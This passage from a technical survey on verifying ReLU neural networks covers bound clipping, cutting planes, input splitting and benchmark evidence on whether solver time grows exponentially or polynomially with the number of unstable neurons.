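VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT published in January 2024, checks for newly stable neurons throughout the search. It also explores several branches in parallel and sometimes restarts the search while keeping what it has learned. With all three changes, it solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, so this figure doesn't show how much stabilisation alone contributed. The earlier comparison on 51 MNIST problems is better evidence of its effect.

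In later results, apparently from the 2024 competition, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each verified 138 ACAS Xu instances. NeuralSAT took 1,317 seconds in total, and α,β-CROWN took 281.

Recomputing every neuron's bounds after each split takes a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues explain that existing solvers based on bound propagation therefore usually keep the neuron bounds computed at the start of the search and improve only the bound on the output. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, updates the neurons' bounds with much less computation.

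### How clipping works

Bound propagation gives linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs. When the solver splits on a neuron, these bounds turn the chosen phase into a linear constraint on the inputs. Clipping uses this constraint to tighten the bounds on other neurons.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with inputs x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, and two neurons in the same layer:

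z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

z₁ ranges from −2 to 22 and z₂ from −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. Suppose the solver splits on the first neuron and considers the case z₁ ≤ 0. If it recomputed the range of z₂ over the original box of inputs, it would get −13 to 5 again.

But z₁ ≤ 0 means x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is also at most 1, and since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ is at least 5/7. In this smaller box, z₂ is at most −2.7, so the second neuron is always inactive and the solver doesn't need to split on it.

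This method is called relaxed clipping because it replaces the set of inputs that satisfy the constraint with the smallest box that contains that set. The solver computes the new box once and uses it for every neuron.

Complete clipping instead finds the exact maximum of z₂ under the constraint. It starts at the corner where z₂ is largest, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2. There z₂ is 5 and z₁ is 22, so z₁ has to fall by 22. Raising x₂ by 1 lowers z₁ by 7 and z₂ by 1, while lowering x₁ by 1 lowers z₁ by 1 and z₂ by 5. The solver raises x₂ first because this reduces z₂ less for each unit that z₁ falls. Raising x₂ to its limit of 1 lowers z₁ to 1. The solver then lowers x₁ to 1, which gives z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −3.

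The main step is sorting the n inputs by the penalty for changing each one, which takes time proportional to n log n. When there are several constraints, the solver handles them one at a time. The bounds are valid but not always the tightest possible.

On one ACAS Xu instance, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.5 seconds to solve the same linear programs. The bounds from clipping were off by 0.00085 on average.

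Clipping can greatly reduce the number of subproblems. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN, the neuron-splitting method in α,β-CROWN, proved robustness for 45.5% of the images with or without clipping. Clipping reduced the average number of subproblems per proved image from 12,621 to 1,037 and the average time from 5.26 to 1.35 seconds.

### Choosing the right neurons

Suppose a solver could prove a property by splitting on one particular neuron, giving a tree with two leaves. If it first splits on k neurons that have no effect on the property, it creates 2^k subproblems and still has to split each one on the neuron that matters. The tree then has 2^(k+1) leaves, or 2,048 for k = 10.

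A solver usually can't determine in advance which split will work best, so it estimates how much each split would help. One common score, BaBSR, multiplies the largest error of a neuron's triangle relaxation by a weight for how much that error loosens the bound on the output. A neuron with a wide range therefore gets a low score if the output hardly depends on it.

Zhou and colleagues use the same score to choose which neurons to tighten with complete clipping. The table shows averages per instance on the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

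| Neurons tightened | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per layer, chosen at random | 712 | 29.1 s |
| 20 per layer, highest scores | 640 | 24.3 s |
| All | 521 | 36.5 s |

Choosing by score reduced both the number of subproblems and the time. Tightening every neuron produced the smallest tree but took the longest. These results don't measure the effect of choosing which neuron to split on, where a poor choice can double the remaining work.

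### Excluding groups of cases

A solver can also learn from subproblems it has already finished, for example by recording the clauses described in the section on certificates.

A cutting plane expresses such a clause as a linear inequality. Let aᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the solver has shown that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 3 active and neuron 2 inactive. Then every counterexample must satisfy

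a₁ − a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1.

The relaxation allows values between 0 and 1, for example a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.2 and a₃ = 0.9. The left side is then 1.7, so the new inequality excludes this point. A cutting plane can therefore tighten the relaxation before the solver splits on any of the three neurons, whereas a clause helps only after the solver has fixed some of their phases.

Zhou and colleagues compared β-CROWN with two methods that add cutting planes. GCP-CROWN gets these planes from CPLEX, a commercial optimiser, while BICCOS derives them from the search. The table gives averages per proved instance, without clipping.

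| Benchmark | Method | Proved | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oval22 | β-CROWN | 66.7% | 30,950 | 29.4 s |
| | GCP-CROWN | 83.3% | 16,615 | 63.5 s |
| | BICCOS | 83.3% | 12,730 | 31.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | β-CROWN | 45.5% | 12,621 | 5.3 s |
| | GCP-CROWN | 48.5% | 8,186 | 4.8 s |
| | BICCOS | 48.5% | 3,623 | 3.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | β-CROWN | 83.3% | 2,106 | 9.2 s |
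| | GCP-CROWN | 87.5% | 7,091 | 18.0 s |
| | BICCOS | 87.5% | 5,429 | 16.7 s |

On the first two benchmarks, cutting planes helped the solver prove more properties with fewer subproblems on average. The additional properties were probably harder than the others, so the averages may understate how much the search trees shrank. On the residual network, the average number of subproblems rose, but a few difficult, newly solved instances could account for the whole increase even if cutting planes enlarged no tree.

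### Splitting the inputs

When a network has few inputs, the solver can divide the input region instead of splitting on neurons. The network usually has fewer unstable neurons and a tighter relaxation over a smaller box. Dividing the range of each of five inputs into eight parts gives 8^5 = 32,768 boxes, however many neurons the network has. With 784 pixels as inputs, even halving every range once would give 2^784 boxes.

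α,β-CROWN uses this method for ACAS Xu. It examined about 52,000 subproblems per verified instance, roughly twice as many as in the average tree from Marabou's certificates. The two averages cover different sets of instances, but they suggest that input splitting does well here because each subproblem is cheap, not because the tree is especially small. A GPU can bound many boxes at the same time.

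Clipping also works with input splitting. Suppose the solver has to prove f(x) ≥ 0 for two inputs between 0 and 1, and bound propagation shows that f(x) ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. This bound can be as low as −0.5, so it doesn't prove the property for the whole box. But any counterexample must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, so neither input can exceed 0.5. The solver can discard three quarters of the box before it splits again.

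Relaxed clipping tends to be less effective when there are many inputs. It can lower an input's upper limit only if higher values would violate the constraint even with every other input set as favourably as possible. With thousands of pixels, the other inputs can usually compensate for a higher value.

A problem with few inputs can still produce a large tree. Zhou and colleagues also verified a controller for a simulated quadrotor with six inputs, over a much larger region than is usual for image classifiers. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping in 22 hours with 1.1 billion.

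### A smaller tree can take longer

The next table shows results on three benchmarks where the solver splits the inputs. LSNC contains neural network controllers, and NN4Sys contains networks for tasks in computer systems. Times and subproblem counts are totals over all verified instances. Relaxed clipping is a variant that clips each half after a split. The last column is total time divided by the number of subproblems, and it does not appear in the paper.

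| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Total time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | none | 142,293,985 | 115 s | 0.8 µs |
| | relaxed | 66,412,652 | 98 s | 1.5 µs |
| | complete | 5,334,421 | 84 s | 16 µs |
| ACAS Xu | none | 7,154,387 | 281 s | 39 µs |
| | relaxed | 2,557,715 | 150 s | 59 µs |
| | complete | 1,533,068 | 169 s | 110 µs |
| NN4Sys | none | 4,440,252 | 1,581 s | 356 µs |
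| | relaxed | 2,300,894 | 1,166 s | 507 µs |
| | complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846 s | 1,329 µs |

A verifier can examine fewer subproblems and still take longer. Complete clipping halved the number of subproblems on NN4Sys but increased the solve time by 80%. On LSNC, it reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the time by only 27%.

The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so they may have been measured on different hardware. This doesn't affect the comparison between complete and relaxed clipping. On NN4Sys, complete clipping had 7% fewer subproblems but took 2.4 times as long.

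Fixed overhead also limits how much time a smaller search tree can save. On the easier ACAS Xu instances, complete clipping reduced the average number of subproblems from 12,615 to 6,350, but the time rose from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds.

Clipping helps much more on difficult instances. One ACAS Xu instance accounted for about three quarters of all the subproblems that α,β-CROWN examined on this benchmark without clipping. Complete clipping cut its subproblems from 5.5 million to 112,000 and its time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds. Relaxed clipping needed twice as many subproblems as complete clipping but finished in 2.6 seconds. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN couldn't solve another instance within the time limit. Complete clipping solved it in 6.9 seconds and relaxed clipping in 7.7.

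## Is the measured growth exponential, polynomial or different for each benchmark?

A search tree can be far smaller than 2^U and still grow exponentially. If solve time doubles with every 100 additional unstable neurons, going from U = 1,000 to U = 2,000 multiplies it by 1,024, and going from 2,000 to 3,000 multiplies it by 1,024 again. If solve time grows polynomially, as the cube of U, the same two steps multiply it by 8 and by about 3.4. But over the range of sizes that researchers have measured, the two laws can look almost identical.

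### Telling the two laws apart

An exponential law has the form T = a·2^(U/d), where T is the solve time and d is the number of extra neurons that doubles it. Taking logarithms gives

log T = log a + (U/d)·log 2,

so the points lie on a straight line if the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is ordinary (a log-linear plot). A power law, T = a·U^k, gives

log T = log a + k·log U,

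which is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic (a log-log plot).

Suppose a solver takes 1 second at U = 100 and 8 seconds at U = 200. An exponential law and a polynomial law can both match these two times exactly.

| U | Power law, k = 3 | Exponential, doubling every 33 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 s | 1 s |
| 200 | 8 s | 8 s |
| 400 | 64 s | 512 s |
| 800 | 512 s | 24 days |

Between U = 100 and U = 200, the two curves differ by at most 20%. This is far less than the variation between images on a single network, so even hundreds of measurements in this range might not distinguish the curves. Measurements over two or three doublings of U would easily distinguish them.

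Fixed running time makes it harder to tell exponential growth from polynomial growth. If a solver needs ten seconds to start, its curve is nearly flat for small networks in both cases. A fit has to include the fixed time as a constant or leave out the smallest networks.

### How time-outs flatten a curve

The sizes that best distinguish exponential from polynomial growth are also the ones where a solver is most likely to run out of time. With a limit of 100 seconds, the exponential in the table would produce recorded times of 1, 8 and 100 seconds at U = 100, 200 and 400. The two doublings of U then appear to multiply the time by 8 and 12.5, which looks like a power law with an exponent between 3 and 4. At U = 800 the recorded time is again 100 seconds, so the curve appears to flatten.

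Leaving out the time-outs also makes the fitted curve too flat.

Censored regression avoids both errors. For each instance that finished, it calculates how probable the measured time is under the proposed law, and for each time-out, how probable any time above the limit is. However, it requires an assumption about how solve times vary at each size, and the result becomes unreliable when most of the large instances time out.

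### A fit through two points

The two small convolutional networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified have the same architecture but were trained differently. One has 121 unstable neurons on average and takes 3.52 seconds to verify, while the other has 546 and takes 135.74 seconds.

An exponential that doubles every 81 neurons and a power law with an exponent of about 2.4 both fit the two points exactly. At U = 300, the exponential predicts 16 seconds and the power law 32. At U = 1,000, the exponential predicts about 6,700 seconds and the power law about 590.

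Both laws grow far more slowly than the worst case, which is 2^U for U unstable neurons. With 425 more unstable neurons, 2^U grows by a factor of about 10^128, while the measured time grew by a factor of 39.

Two points are too few to show which law is right, and the other networks in the same experiment fit neither law. Two of them have about 300 unstable neurons each, but one took 46 seconds and the other 312.

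Time-outs on a small share of images can change the fitted law considerably. Verification timed out on 3% of the images for the slower of the two convolutional networks. If the average counts each time-out as 1,200 seconds but those images would have taken 12,000 seconds each, the true average is about 460 seconds. The fitted exponential then doubles every 60 neurons, and the exponent of the power law rises from 2.4 to 3.2.

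Averaging over images can also distort the measured growth. Suppose the exponential that doubles every 81 neurons holds exactly for each image, and a network has U = 100 on half of its images and U = 500 on the other half. Its average U is 300, but its average time is almost three times what the law gives for U = 300, because the slow images dominate the average.

### How scaling is tested for SAT solvers

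Researchers who study SAT solvers use a stricter method called empirical scaling analysis. They generate many random formulas at each of several sizes and take the median solve time at each size. They fit the candidate laws to the medians at the smaller sizes only, then use each fitted law to predict the medians at larger sizes. They repeat the fit on random resamples of the formulas to get a range for each prediction. If the measured median falls outside that range, they reject the law.

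The prediction is the important step because a law with two or three parameters can fit almost any short, smooth curve, but only a law close to the truth is likely to predict times at twice the size.

The method needs instances that a program can generate at any size while everything else stays the same. Trained networks don't meet this condition, because retraining at a new size also changes other properties. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition come closer, because a program generates all their networks.

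### Two-level lattices

TLLVerifyBench, the series of two-level lattices with two inputs, is one of them. The number of linear functions in a lattice, N, ranges from 8 to 64.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) prove in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that shallow networks and two-level lattice networks can be verified in time polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else about the problem stays fixed. Their algorithms use hyperplanes to divide the inputs into polynomially many regions. The network is linear in each region, so one linear program per region is enough.

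Counting regions shows why this works for a lattice with two inputs. Its output depends only on the values and order of its N linear functions. Any two distinct functions are equal along at most one line, so there are at most K = N(N − 1)/2 such lines. The order is fixed within each region between the lines, so each minimum and the final maximum select one function throughout that region. K lines create at most 1 + K + K(K − 1)/2 regions, which is 407 for N = 8 and about two million for N = 64. This bound grows roughly as N^4.

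With n inputs, the same argument gives a bound that grows roughly as N^(2n). This is polynomial for any fixed n, but the exponent would be 1,568 for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels.

Ladner and colleagues list each solver's time on all 32 instances but do not give N for each one. The values of N in the table are inferred from the times, which rise in clear steps after every fourth instance, suggesting four networks of each size in increasing order. The table shows the median time in seconds for the two or three true properties at each size. The parameter counts are approximately 4N^4, which matches the published range of 17,000 to 67 million.

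| N | Parameters | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Vibecheck | CORA | ACT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,000 | 11.1 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 241 |
| 16 | 262,000 | 11.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 343 |
| 24 | 1.3 million | 11.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 8.1 | 40 | 555 |
| 32 | 4.2 million | 11.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 17 | 126 | – |
| 40 | 10 million | 12.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 103 | 308 | – |
| 48 | 21 million | 13.3 | 8.5 | 11 | 177 | – | – |
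| 56 | 39 million | 15.0 | 17 | 22 | 561 | – | – |
| 64 | 67 million | 15.5 | 16 | 35 | 412 | – | – |

(A dash means that the solver proved none of the properties at that size. CORA also missed one of the three at N = 56.)

The weaker solvers proved properties only at small N. NNV's eight proofs are all for N = 24 or less, and nnenum's three are all for N = 8. The time limit averages about 600 seconds, so NNV was already close to it at N = 24.

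ACT's times are regular enough for a small version of the scaling test. A power law fitted to N = 16, 24 and 32 has an exponent of 3.9 and predicts 298 seconds at N = 40, while an exponential fitted to the same sizes predicts 522 seconds. The measured median at N = 40 was 308 seconds. At N = 48, the power law predicts 607 seconds, slightly above the average time limit, and ACT solved no instances.

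The power law clearly fits here, but it probably doesn't describe how search time grows. ACT took about 30 seconds per million parameters at every size from N = 24 to N = 40. It also took as long to find a counterexample for N = 24 (41 seconds) as to prove a property. Most of its time probably went into reading and converting the network, which takes longer as the number of weights grows. A formula can therefore fit solve times accurately but describe the growth of this overhead rather than of the search.

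Vibecheck's times are more ambiguous. From N = 40 to N = 64, a power law with an exponent of 4.0 fits the four median times to within 6%, and an exponential that doubles with every nine additional functions fits them to within 11%. A measurement at N = 128 would distinguish the two, because the power law predicts about nine minutes there and the exponential about an hour and a half.

CORA's times depend heavily on the individual network. At N = 56 it proved two properties in 240 and 561 seconds and failed on the third, but the two it proved at N = 64 took 382 and 441 seconds. The benchmark chooses the threshold in each property at random, so the margin varies between instances. With two or three proofs per size, this variation can hide the effect of N.

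### Random 3-SAT formulas

The other generated benchmark, SAT ReLU, has the opposite structure, with only one hidden layer and between 2 and 100 inputs, one for each variable in the formula. The theorem for shallow networks applies only if the number of inputs is fixed. When it isn't, the class of networks with one hidden layer contains the instances that make verification NP-complete. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) cites both results in its survey of the small literature on the complexity of verification.

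These networks also have many unstable neurons. In the encoding by Katz and colleagues, which the benchmark adapts, the input to each clause's neuron ranges from −2 to 1, so every clause adds an unstable neuron. The network for a formula with 500 clauses therefore has U of at least 500 in this encoding.

Yet α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances, half of which are unsatisfiable formulas that require a proof. Bright's proofs took 0.13 to 1.49 seconds.

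The instances alternate between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Bright's times are similar within each neighbouring pair, so the two formulas in a pair probably have about the same size. In nearly every pair, Bright took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to prove unsatisfiability than to find a satisfying assignment, even though its total time varied severalfold between pairs. Larger formulas therefore slowed the rest of Bright's run but apparently not the search itself.

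This doesn't show that worst-case instances are easy. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where they change from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. The benchmark uses between one and five clauses per variable, so many of its formulas are probably well away from that ratio. Unsatisfiable formulas with few clauses per variable are extremely rare unless someone constructs them, and a constructed contradiction can be as small as eight clauses, one for each combination of signs for three variables. Even at the hardest ratio, 100 variables are few for a modern SAT solver.

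The four solvers that solved every instance can all call Gurobi, which has its own methods for problems with 0–1 variables. These methods may help but are not essential, because CORA solved all 50 unsatisfiable formulas without it.

PyRAT, by contrast, proved 39 of the 50, most of them in less than a second, but one took 77 seconds and it didn't finish the other 11 within the limit of about 100 seconds. If Bright's time is a rough guide to the size of a formula, PyRAT failed on most of the largest. It also failed on some of medium size, while proving others of similar size in half a second. Its time therefore depends on size and on something else about the formula. That could be the ratio of clauses to variables, but the competition report doesn't give the number of clauses or variables for individual instances.

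A better test of exponential growth would keep the ratio at 4.27 and increase the number of variables until every solver failed.

### Different solvers have different growth rates

On the lattices, every solver received the same networks and properties. From N = 8 to N = 64, the median time for a proof rose by a factor of 1.4 for NeuralSAT, 7 for α,β-CROWN (from about 1.1 to 7.5 seconds), 8 for Bright, 18 for Vibecheck, 55 for PyRAT and 118 for CORA. NeuralSAT's factor is small partly because a fixed overhead of about 11 seconds hides most of the growth. The slope of a measured curve therefore depends on the solver as well as the benchmark.

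Solvers also fail on different instances. CORA and Bright each proved 19 of the 20 true lattice properties; CORA missed one at N = 56, and Bright missed one at N = 32.

The differences between benchmarks are much larger:

- On the neural network controllers in LSNC, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties. PyRAT proved none, although it solved every ACAS Xu instance.
- nnenum solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing controller, but only 22 of the 180 in the CORA benchmark.
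- The solver CORA proved more of the unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas than PyRAT. On a benchmark of image generators, PyRAT proved eight properties and CORA none.

A network that is too hard for one solver may be easy for another. Running several solvers in parallel and stopping at the first answer gives a lower runtime curve than any solver alone, but uses more total computation. A single solver's curve is therefore only an upper limit on how hard the instances are.

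Some of these differences may come from errors. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the next best solver, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No solver found a counterexample, but the benchmark excludes images for which a strong attack had already found one. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its lead would be more convincing with certificates.

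### Three ways to read the measurements

Solve time may grow exponentially with U, but at a small rate. The main argument for this is theoretical. A network with at most 7v hidden neurons can encode a 3-SAT formula with v variables and at most five clauses per variable. The best known 3-SAT algorithms have a guaranteed running time of about 1.31^v, which doubles every 18 neurons in networks that use all 7v. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in v. So some networks probably have solve times that grow exponentially, at a rate well below one doubling per neuron.

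*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* reports roughly exponential growth with the diameter of the input region. This gives some experimental support for exponential growth, but the diameter affects more than U.

If a single exponential law in U held for trained networks, different experiments should give similar doubling distances. The next table gives these distances for the pair of networks above and for the five pairs that Xiao and colleagues trained with and without their stability penalty. The last column gives the exponent of the power law through each pair's two points.

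| Images, radius | U | Mean time | Doubling every | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 (Tjeng) | 121 → 546 | 3.52 → 135.74 s | 81 neurons | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 101 → 278 | 0.49 → 6.43 s | 48 neurons | 2.5 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 108 → 198 | 1.13 → 9.41 s | 29 neurons | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 102 → 161 | 2.78 → 11.80 s | 28 neurons | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 234 → 360 | 13.50 → 21.75 s | 183 neurons | 1.1 |
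| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54 → 666 | 22.33 → 82.91 s | 323 neurons | 0.5 |

The doubling distance varies by a factor of more than eleven, and the exponent by a factor of almost seven. Time limits explain part of this variation because they cap the measured times. In the last row, an average of 83 seconds under a limit of 120 suggests that many images timed out and that the true growth was faster. The other rows still differ widely, and no single doubling distance or exponent fits them all.

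Growth may also be polynomial over the range of sizes that people verify in practice. The lattices are the strongest evidence for this, because a theorem predicts polynomial growth and several solvers handled networks with 67 million parameters in well under a minute. The run times of Ren and colleagues on barrier certificates are also consistent with polynomial growth, since they grew far more slowly than 2^N.

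However, all of these networks have between two and four inputs. The theorem gives a polynomial bound for a fixed number of inputs, but the exponent rises with that number, so the bound is not useful for image classifiers with thousands of inputs. A polynomial may fit the solve times of those classifiers even if the growth is exponential, because the time limit cuts off the longest runs.

The measurements best fit the view that no single law in U or network size covers every benchmark, because margin, training and the number of inputs matter more. In the CORA benchmark, width and depth cannot explain why one network was trivial to verify and no solver could verify another, because only the training method differed. U does not reliably predict difficulty either, since several solvers finished in seconds on 3-SAT networks with hundreds of unstable neurons.

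This reading is also the easiest to defend, because almost any new result is compatible with it. We can't use it to predict solve time for a new network without knowing how margin, training and the number of inputs affect that time. It also allows for exponential growth within every family of networks, at different rates. Solve time could follow 2^(U/d), with a small d (faster growth) when margins are narrow and a large d (slower growth) when training has kept the bounds tight.
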